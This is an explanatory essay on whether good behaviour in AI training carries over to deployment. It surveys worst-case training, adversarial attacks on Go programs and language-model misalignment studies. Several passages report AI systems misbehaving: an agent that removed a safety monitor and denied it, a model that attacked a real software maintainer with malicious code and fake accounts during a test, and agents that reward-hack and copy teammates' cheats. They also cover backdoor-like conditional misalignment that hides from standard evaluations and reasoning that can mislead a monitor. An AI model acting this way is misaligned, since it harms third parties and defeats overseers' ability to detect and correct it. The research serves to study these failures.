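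Describing good judgment also doesn't show that training produces it. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The company is exploring new training methods for the five values and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), will share results in later updates. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how well the models apply the values in situations the training did not include.

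### A guarantee for varied distributions

The closest formal relative of this view comes from Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*. They consider a known domain of possible inputs, each with one right answer, and ask how badly a model could do on any distribution that is spread widely enough over the domain. They measure spread by entropy, written $H$, which is highest for the uniform distribution $u$. The distributionally diverse risk of a model $f$ is its worst expected loss over all distributions with nearly that much entropy:

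$$r_{\text{dd}}(f; \gamma) = \max_{q:\; H(q)\, \ge\, H(u) - \gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\,[\ell(f; x)]$$

A distribution spread evenly over a fraction $s$ of the domain has entropy $\log(1/s)$ below the maximum. With $\gamma = 1$, the set therefore includes every distribution spread evenly over at least 37% of the domain.

This is still an uncertainty set, but its centre is the uniform distribution instead of the training distribution. A deployment distribution can be far from the training data and still be covered if it is varied and stays in the domain. Loukas and colleagues prove that if a trainer can reach the same error rate on any training distribution, training on the uniform one gives the best guarantee for every $\gamma$. Suppose instead that the training distribution gives half the domain a total probability of 1%. A classifier with a training error of 1% could be wrong everywhere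 in that half. A classifier with the same error under uniform training is wrong on only 1% of the domain.

If $r$ is the error rate on the uniform distribution, a simplified form of their bound is

$$r_{\text{dd}} \;\le\; \min\left\{ \frac{\gamma + \log 2}{\log(1/r)},\;\; r + \sqrt{\gamma/2} \right\}.$$

| Smallest share of the domain an even spread may occupy | $\gamma$ | Bound on error, $r = 1\%$ | Bound on error, $r = 0.01\%$ |
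|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 17% | 9% |
| 37% | 1 | 37% | 18% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 65% | 33% |
| 1% | 4.6 | none | 58% |

Making the model a hundred times more accurate only halves the bound in the first three rows. Loukas and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect robustness to every diverse shift unless $\gamma$ stays small.

A small $\gamma$ leaves out distributions dominated by a few kinds of situation, including the shifts that matter most for proxy goals. If levels with displaced coins make up 1% of the domain, a wall-runner has a uniform error of only 1%, but covering a deployment in which every coin is displaced requires a $\gamma$ of at least 4.6. The set also leaves out inputs beyond the domain. Using it assumes that the right answer to each input never changes, so it would not cover the retailer's discount emails, which came to predict the opposite of what they had before.

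Whether uniform training exposes an agent that always runs to the wall therefore depends on the domain. With 20 equally common coin positions, the agent fails in 95% of levels, so training will expose it. But if the coin is always at the wall, uniform training is the same as the original CoinRun training. Loukas and colleagues suggest that for very large models the domain might be the set of all natural objects, but nobody can sample evenly from that set, and what counts as "evenly" depends on how one describes the objects.

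They offer two remedies for non-uniform training data. One is to give more weight to examples from thinly covered regions, which improved results in their experiments when they could estimate the density of the data reasonably well. They recommend limiting the weights, because very large ones make the result depend on a few examples.

The other remedy is gentle fine-tuning, which keeps a broadly trained model close to its starting point. This fits work on language models, cited in the paper, which observed that performance on familiar and unfamiliar data rises together only near the start of fine-tuning. The paper's theorem offers weaker support. It bounds the diverse risk by the training error plus twice the distance that fine-tuning moves the model, but assumes that the starting model gives every answer equal probability on every input. To improve on guessing by some amount, fine-tuning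 must move such a model at least that far, so the bound never falls below the error rate of guessing.

Loukas and colleagues state that their result about uniform training does not account for inductive bias. Inductive bias is half of the informal argument for breadth, and perhaps the more important half, since real training data never cover a domain evenly. Accounting for it would require a theory of how particular networks generalize.

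### Forecasting goals from training history

If inductive bias is regular enough, developers could predict what a training process will produce instead of bounding the worst case. Brown and Young tried this with their maze agents. They found that a ranking of objects predicted about 90% of held-out choices. Because they fitted each ranking to an agent's own choices, this was not a forecast of what training would produce, but it showed that the preferences were coherent enough to be worth forecasting.

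Their forecasting method, latent policy gradients, starts from a description of the training alone. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. The chance that the agent picks object A over object B, if it reaches either, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}.$$

Simulated training on a goal then raises the values of that goal's features until the goal as a whole reaches a target. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn and the target is 2, an agent that trains on a red cross and then on a red diamond develops as follows:

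| Feature | After the red cross | After the red diamond as well | After the red diamond alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the red diamond already has a value of 1 because it is red. Training adds only the missing 1, split equally between red and diamond. If the agent is then offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, it should choose the cross 62% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded a diamond. Reversing the order of the stages makes it prefer the diamond.

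The real agents showed all these effects. They kept their values from the first stage, and they came to value a feature more if it appeared in both goals. That shared feature also limited how much they valued the new one. Training on some features changed how much agents valued others, so the full model includes a table of these influences and of how easily agents learn each feature. Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 adjustable parameters to 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze.

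The model predicted preferences better than every simpler alternative in the study, such as one that considered only the last stage of training. It also passed two harder tests. It predicted the preferences of agents with two stages of training after being fitted only to agents with one, and those of agents with distractors after being fitted only to agents without them. These results are the most encouraging part of the study, because a forecast for a large system would also have to cover an untried kind of training. The order of the stages mattered less than the example suggests, since a version of the model that ignored it did nearly as well.

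A forecast for a large system would need a list of the features that its goals could depend on. In the mazes, the experimenters chose the four colours and six shapes themselves. A model whose list omitted the coin's position could not predict what a CoinRun agent would do when the coin moved. Values would also have to add up across features, or combine in some other way that researchers knew. Brown and Young warn that more complex goals may not break down this way.

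The regularities would also have to hold across scale. Nobody can train 298 copies of a leading language model to fit the adjustable numbers, so developers would have to fit them on small models and extrapolate. Brown and Young used one network design, one learning algorithm, one random seed per agent and at most two training stages, whereas a language model goes through several very different stages. The agents in the mazes also had no reason to behave differently when someone was measuring their preferences.

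Even a good forecast is a different thing from a guarantee. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a forecaster predicts an expected loss of $\hat V$, and its predictions of behaviour are wrong in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the situations in deployment, the true expected loss is at most

$$\hat V + \delta.$$

Developers can measure $\delta$ only in situations they can test. A forecaster that is right 99% of the time in those situations might still be wrong mostly in the rare situations where a mistake would be catastrophic. The bound would then fail under the same shifts as the system itself. Forecasts can still help direct training. If developers learn that an agent will probably value crosses after its next stage of training, they can add mazes in which going to the cross is a mistake.

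## Do chosen sets contain the shifts that occur?

A worst-case guarantee applies in deployment only if the deployment distribution lies inside the uncertainty set. Supporters of chosen sets expect this to happen often enough to be useful, and sceptics do not. Past shifts give some evidence, because researchers have data from two places or two periods for many tasks. They can train models on the first dataset without using the second, then test whether models trained for the worst case do better on the second than models trained in the ordinary way.

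### Census records, taxis and road accidents

Liu, Wang and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on tabular data (records arranged in rows and columns) in *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (2023). Their models predict, for example, whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, whether a road accident is severe and whether a taxi ride takes at least half an hour. The August 2025 revision covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of training and test distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. The 2023 version had 5 datasets, 22 methods and about 86,000 configurations. Lenders and doctors rely on tabular data, but *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that researchers had paid little attention to how such data shift.

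Most research on deployment shift concerns changes in the mix of inputs (X-shifts), but Liu and colleagues found that changes in the outcome for a given input (Y|X-shifts) were the most common kind in their data. In a 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, the study's senior author, Namkoong, put the share at 80% of 169 pairs.

To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers use a shared distribution $S$ of inputs that are common in both places. Let $L_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ in the training distribution $P$, and $L_Q(x)$ its average loss on the same input in the test distribution $Q$. The total rise in loss then splits into three parts:

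$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[L_P]}_{\text{X-shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[L_P]}_{\text{Y|X-shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]}_{\text{X-shift}}$$

The method estimates $S$ by training a classifier to predict whether an input came from training or the new place, then giving the most weight to inputs whose origin the classifier cannot predict. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 20% in training to 30% in the new place across all cases, and from 22% to 29% on the shared inputs. The seven-point rise on shared inputs is the part of the ten-point total that comes from the Y|X-shift.

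The 80% figure covers only pairs in which performance fell significantly, so it leaves out X-shifts that caused no such drop. Many of the pairs also compare American states. The figure therefore doesn't show how common Y|X-shifts are in general, but it counts against any set that lets only the mix of inputs vary.

The worst-case methods did no better than ordinary ones. Of the five in the 2023 version, two used sets based on density ratios, two were variants designed to ignore outliers, and one used named groups. They were competitive, for example, when models trained on New York taxi rides had to predict rides in Bogotá, but fell behind when models trained on Californian accidents had to predict accidents in Oregon. Methods that combine many decision trees were among the most accurate in six of the seven settings the researchers examined closely. But their accuracy fell about as much as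 that of other methods from the training location to the new one, so they probably did well because they fitted the training data better.

That comparison was somewhat unfair to worst-case training, because the researchers built all five worst-case methods on neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data. A later analysis of 10,000 worst-case models, described by Namkoong, varied the type of model, the set's distance measure, its radius and the rule for choosing settings. The type of model mattered most. The effect of the choice of set differed between prediction tasks, even in direction. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model class and the tuning matter more than the set or its radius. Hu and colleagues' proof that sets based on density ratios often leave the ranking of classifiers unchanged makes this less surprising.

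Namkoong also looked at the distributions the opponent picked and found that they did not match the real states. When the researchers trained tree-based models on one of these distributions to predict public health insurance, accuracy rose in the worst of 50 states but dropped a lot overall. The method is designed to protect the worst case even when that lowers the average, though few users would accept such a large drop. The mismatch does not prove that the real states lay outside the set, because a set can contain all 50 states even if its worst member resembles none of them.

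### Why the income model failed in Puerto Rico

One case shows a problem that a wider uncertainty set can't fix. Liu and colleagues trained a model on Californians to predict who earns at least $50,000 from nine features, including education and occupation. Its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico. To find out why, they modelled income separately in each place and used a small decision tree to find the people for whom the two models differed most, who were mainly college-educated people in management, business and education.

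Such jobs depend on communication, and most people speak English in California but Spanish in Puerto Rico. The data had no column for language. When the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census survey, the drop in accuracy shrank to 2.1 points. In the 2023 version, the new column significantly improved the results of all 22 methods in Puerto Rico.

To see how one column can do this, write $C$ for proficiency in English. The relationship that the first model learned is an average over a variable it could not see:

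$$\Pr(Y \mid X) = \sum_{c} \Pr(Y \mid X, C = c)\,\Pr(C = c \mid X)$$

If income depends on $X$ and $C$ in the same way everywhere, but fewer people with a given $X$ speak fluent English in one place than in another, then $\Pr(Y \mid X)$ differs between the two places. In an invented example, the model cannot tell apart the members of a group of management graduates. In both places, 70% of the fluent speakers and 30% of the others earn at least $50,000.

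| | California | Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 95% | 30% |
| Earn at least $50,000 | 68% | 42% |
| Accuracy of predicting "high" for everyone | 68% | 42% |
| Accuracy of predicting "low" for everyone | 32% | 58% |
| Accuracy of predicting "high" only for fluent speakers | 70% | 70% |

A trainer without the language column could enlarge the set slightly to include Puerto Rico, since low earners within the group become only 1.8 times as common there. But a model that has to do well in both places and cannot tell fluent speakers from others can guarantee no more than 50% accuracy, which it gets by tossing a coin, because any prediction that helps in one place hurts in the other. Enlarging the set this way would also let the opponent make low earners 1.8 times as common among nurses or farmers, who may not have undergone any such shift.

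Adding the column turns the Y|X-shift into an X-shift. This shift is large, since people who are not fluent become 14 times as common, but it does not harm a model that has learned how income depends on language, so ordinary training is enough. Reddy and colleagues saw the same effect in their simulations.

However, Liu and colleagues found the missing variable by studying data from Puerto Rico, and Duan and colleagues point out that deployment data are often unavailable while developers are building a model. The remedy is also specific to the shift, since adding English proficiency made no significant difference to models moved from California to South Dakota. A second remedy, collecting 250 labelled examples from the group where the two places differed most, improved accuracy more than collecting 250 at random, but it too requires people to label and a way to know which group to sample.

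A follow-up, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), looks for a more general remedy. It covers 7,650 shifts between places and uses a language model to turn each record, along with background information about the place, into numbers. The background information can stand in for unrecorded variables. The method still adapts the model to the new place after training, because under a Y|X-shift the original data may contain little information about that place.

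### Altered photographs and new photographs

With images, researchers can measure how well protection against one set of changes carries over to others. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models that recognize objects in photographs, drawn from research on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The 213 test conditions included synthetic shifts, which altered existing pictures by adding blur, noise or changes designed to mislead a model, and natural shifts, which used unaltered pictures from new sources.

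More accurate models tend to do better on new pictures too, so a raw score does not show whether a method adds any robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard model's accuracy under a shift from its accuracy on the original test. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that curve:

$$\rho = \text{accuracy under shift} - \beta(\text{original accuracy})$$

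If standard models that score 80% on the original test usually score 68% on the new one, a model that scores 80% on the original and 70% on the new one has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

Robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of pictures that researchers gathered to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and −0.05 for adversarial changes. Adversarial training is worst-case training over an uncertainty set made up of small alterations to each picture. Developers chose a set that they could define precisely and search efficiently, but the new photographs mostly differed from the old ones in other ways.

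The one exception was a test of recognizing an object across neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection of clips and 4.9 on another. Neighbouring frames are slightly altered versions of each other, so here the set resembled the shift. But adversarial training had also made these models less accurate in general. On the worst frames, they still scored below comparable ordinary models, by an average of 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second.

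Only training on larger and more varied image datasets helped with several natural shifts, and the benefit was small. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One model trained on 300 million images showed no benefit. Training on smaller subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, which suggests that effective robustness does not depend on the number of similar images.

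Later evidence qualifies the finding. While Taori and colleagues were finishing their study, another group released ImageNet-R, a test made of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. On that test, extra data gave up to 29.1 points of effective robustness. One adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points and was also more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. So training on a synthetic set can sometimes help with a natural shift that looks quite unlike it. In 2024 Namkoong still summarized work on ImageNet as showing that larger training datasets provide robustness and changes to the algorithm do not, and that the cost of collecting data is the constraint.

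### Go programs and new opponents

In Go, the rules and the definition of winning never change. A shift can only change which positions come up, so the problems seen in Puerto Rico can't occur. The best programs are far stronger than any human in ordinary play. If training against a set of known threats could produce general robustness, Go should be one of the easiest places to see it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones, which KataGo does not defend in time. The attacking program beat KataGo in 97% of games but loses to human amateurs. A human expert also learned to carry out the attack without computer assistance.

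Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added hand-written positions based on the attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they built a new Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the old design. They then trained new attackers against each of the three resulting programs. Searching more positions before each move usually makes a program harder to beat.

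| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
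| Different neural network | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks they had trained on. The program with hand-written positions never lost to the original attacker, but after retraining with 8% as much computing power as the defence used, that attacker won 92% of games. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a human would handle the same way as the old one. KataGo had learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general idea, much as the CoinRun agents learned a location instead of an object.

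Training did make attacks harder. The attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program when the program searched 512 positions, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096. So the defended set gave some protection against attacks outside it, but not enough to rely on.

Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a population of opponents might find and remove such weaknesses automatically. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test of two such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. Both made agents harder to exploit than training against the game's built-in opponent did. But a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every agent more than half the time, and people could beat the agents fairly consistently by holding a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment.

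The pattern also appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Adversarial training cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker, trained from scratch, then found a weak point that the first had not used.

The weakness in Go seems to have persisted. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people can now beat the best programs with messy, apparently foolish moves, even after giving the program a head start of nine stones. He was speaking on a livestream and not reporting a measured win rate, but his claim fits the earlier experiments. In ordinary play, programs are still stronger than top players. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo,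 took a head start of two stones against KataGo and won 2–1, which 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes as an upset.

### Is the set at fault, or the principle?

Defenders of worst-case training can accept all of these results and reply that the experiments used badly chosen sets, since nobody should expect protection from a set that does not describe the shift. Namkoong, who has developed worst-case methods, likewise says that researchers have mostly picked sets for mathematical convenience and should model them on real shifts instead. He considers the methods useful when someone can describe the shift succinctly, as with performance across demographic groups. The same researchers have continued to refine the tools, and *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with 79 worst-case methods.

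The data offer some support for this reply. The worst-case methods improved markedly when Liu and colleagues chose settings by testing models on Puerto Rican data, whereas three rules that used only Californian data made little difference. In finance, *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* tested portfolios on later market data. Its method, which learns the radius from past errors, did much better than one that made no allowance for forecast error. A carefully tuned fixed radius gave slightly higher returns than the learned one, so the benefit came mainly from robustness itself rather than from learning the radius.

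But the Puerto Rican result also supports the sceptic. Information from the place of deployment improved the methods, and it improved the tree-based models that use no uncertainty set too. Sets designed around a known shift were not reliable either. For a shift in health insurance between Nebraska and Louisiana, the researchers allowed only selected relationships to change, and performance varied a lot depending on which ones they selected.

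Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they think that training against enough different attacks might make a program fully robust. The bottleneck was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Their view would gain support if each new attack took much more computing power to find as the collection grew. If new attacks were still easy to find after thousands had been collected, that would suggest that no collection of manageable size covers the game.

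But the reply can excuse any failure, because after every bad result a defender can say that the set was wrong. Experiments can't refute the theorem, but they can show whether worst-case training is worth using. In a fair test, trainers would commit to their sets before seeing any deployment data, and ordinary training would get the same type of model and the same amount of tuning. The deployment data would then be used to check whether the shift lay inside the set and which model did better.

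The strongest evidence against the principle would be a run of cases in which the shift lay inside a carefully chosen set and worst-case training still gave no benefit. Suppose the guaranteed error is at most 45%, and in deployment the worst-case model errs on 31% of cases and the ordinary model on 30%. The guarantee holds, but the trainer has gained nothing from it. If shifts instead kept falling outside the sets that well-informed people chose, the principle would still hold, but only for trainers who already know what shift to expect.

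None of these studies tested whether the chosen sets contained the real shifts. Liu and colleagues compared performance and looked at worst-case distributions, but did not report whether each real shift lay inside each set. Taori and colleagues could not include models trained with the general worst-case methods, because nobody had released any for ImageNet. Checking is also hard because, with 18 columns of census data, most exact combinations of answers appear once or never, so we can't measure directly from a sample how much more common each has become.

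## Does good behaviour in training predict deployment?

Good behaviour may carry over from training to deployment even when no uncertainty set covers the shift between them. People who rely on broad training expect this, and experiments with language models can test it. To judge a failure, we need to know which situations training covered, what changed afterwards, and whether a developer could have included that change in the uncertainty set beforehand.

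### Two policies in one model

The cleanest demonstration is an artificial one, from *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a language model out of conditional policies, which behave differently in different situations. The simplest version has two, Alice and Bob. Every prompt is a multiple-choice science question preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,500 transcripts, half from each policy. Under either label, the model then replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

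Next the researchers applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost always. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. When they trained on label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob and refused under label A.

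To see why, write the model as a mixture in which policy $\pi_i$ has weight $w_i$:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the reply. Suppose training can change only the weights, and sets each one through an adjustable number $\eta_i$, with $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. If $r_i$ is the average reward that policy $i$ earns on the training prompts, and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture, then gradient ascent on the reward changes each number at the rate

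$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Policies that earn more than the average gain weight and the others lose it. Behaviour on prompts outside training does not appear in the formula. If both policies are right 65% of the time when they answer, training on label A moves the model down this table:

| Chance of replying as Alice | Accuracy under label A | Accuracy under label B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
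| 90% | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.01 |

The measured accuracy started at 0.40 because the researchers scored only the model's most likely reply, which magnified small imbalances between Alice and Bob. In preliminary runs with randomly sampled replies, accuracy under label A rose from 0.30 to 0.60, roughly matching the calculation.

The formula also shows that training can change the balance between policies that agree on every training situation, even though training scores cannot separate them. If two policies both earn the highest reward and a third earns less, whichever of the two starts with more weight gains faster, and its lead grows. This is a simple form of inductive bias, and a second experiment seems to show it.

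In that experiment the labels were years from 2024 to 2027, and three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning data respectively. Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model on questions from 2025. The 2025 and 2026 policies answer those equally well, but the 2025 policy was three times as common in the fine-tuning data, and after training it produced 81% of replies. Training on questions from 2026 raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, so each round of retraining fixed the model's answers only for the year it covered.

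A version with six labels had 20 policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the only policy that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E.

Anyone could have specified a wider set in these experiments by adding the missing labels, but this would not have been enough in the idealized mixture. With half the training prompts under each label, Alice and Bob would earn the same reward, so neither would gain weight. Training would have to produce a new policy that answers under both labels, which real training can do but the idealized mixture can't, because it only reweights existing policies.

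Barzdukas and colleagues stress that they built the failures in and do not expect natural ones to resemble them closely. The effect also appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters, with two different question sets in place of labels, and with policies that differed in the language of their reasoning rather than in a name. The researchers found it hard to combine these variations in one model. Their result shows that training can succeed while behaviour elsewhere gets worse, but not how often this happens.

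### Safety training that covered only chat

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a similar split that nobody had written into the training data. In training environments like those Anthropic uses for its products, a model learned reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The model then misbehaved in other ways too. After chat-style safety training, it behaved well in chat but not in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out work.

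The safety training covered conversations, but the model was then given a different kind of task. A developer could have foreseen this change, since the reward hacking arose in training on tasks, not in conversation. Widening the set would have taken more work, because conduct is harder to judge over a long task than in a single reply.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that tests can miss such a split. Earlier work had found that a model that learns to write insecure code without warning the user also starts to give harmful or dishonest answers to unrelated questions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. Afterwards the models could pass the standard test questions, but the bad answers came back when a prompt contained cues from coding, such as a request to format the reply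 as a Python string.

Mixing good and bad examples in a single dataset had much the same effect. These are the rates of misaligned answers from GPT-4o:

| Share of insecure code in training | Standard questions | Same questions, coding format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

A developer who asked only the standard questions would have seen almost no sign of a problem in either model.

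In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and all the fish recipes contained poison. When the fish recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It replied normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. It scored as well as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness, so a general loss of competence does not explain the change.

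Role-play might explain it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the model learns "conditional personas", different characters for different contexts, which resembles the mixture of Alice and Bob. If so, chat training changes which character appears in chat and leaves the other available. Role-play would still matter in practice, because code written in character is just as insecure. But most of these test questions are requests for advice or opinions, and the model's answers are weaker evidence about what it would do with real tools.

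The experimenters knew which cues to try because they had chosen the bad data. A developer who had not noticed the bad examples in its training data would not know whether to test for fish, Python strings or something else, and the set of possible cues has no obvious boundary.

The safety training partly carried over. It reduced or removed bad answers to standard questions, and Dubiński and colleagues report that their treatments also lowered the rate of bad answers when cues were present. They consider the treatments worth using as long as developers do not take a clean score on standard questions as proof.

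Teaching a model a different attitude to reward hacking did not prevent the problem either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines models trained on artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The hope was that hacking would then stay an isolated habit. The paper reports that the models seemed to accept the idea but became significantly more misaligned after reinforcement learning, with misalignment rising as the hacking began. They ended up worse than models whose prompts permitted hacking. The views these models professed before reinforcement learning were therefore a poor guide to how they behaved afterwards.

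### The AI Security Institute's July test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a gap between a model's statements and its conduct. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

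During the run, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have mistaken a real person for a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the run in a simulator with no internet connection, starting just before the malicious submission. In long tasks, a model continues from a written summary of its earlier work. The researchers removed misleading words from this summary and added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the situation.

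With about four added facts about the target, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts added. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Other models showed the same gap to a lesser extent. Of the seven in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three of the models that had shown a gap showed little or none.

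Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, and all of its invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be a machine because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish the task. They call their evidence for this cause indirect because they lack details of the training. A mistaken belief may also be part of the explanation, since a model in an exercise that really is half simulated has some reason to doubt what it reads.

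Without those details, nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly which situations the safety training covered. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that it may have generalized better to direct questions than to long and difficult tasks. The shift, then, was that the model met the same facts while stuck partway through a task. A developer could have specified this shift beforehand by asking what a model might do when every permitted route fails. AISI later used an automated process to write 100 scenarios of this kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs on them, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 0% to 8%.

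Some of the low figures may reflect practical obstacles rather than restraint. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but when it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, as did the reasoning of Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Other models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that holds back because of practical barriers may stop doing so as it becomes more skilled.

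Failures this serious seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of, which did not include AISI's, and nothing else as severe. Much of this material came from the company's own tests and training, so it is weaker evidence of how often such failures occur in public use. Reasoning that excuses an attack can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an incident for this reason.

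### Cheating that spreads between agents

In all these cases the model worked alone or with a user. Companies increasingly deploy agents in teams that read each other's work, and in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how this affects their behaviour. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to write code that tricks the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

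The model's parameters were the same in every condition, so only its inputs differed. Incompetence cannot explain the result either, because an agent had to write working code to cheat, but only one word and an explanation to be honest.

Vaid considers two explanations. The first is that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. Telling lone agents in a single sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, although they had seen no cheat. When the file included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The second explanation is that a teammate's cheat supplies a method that works where every honest attempt fails. An anonymous piece of cheating code raised the number of lone agents who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents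 who saw one still cheated. Both explanations are probably partly right. The first is more charitable to the agents, because they had received conflicting signals about what their users wanted.

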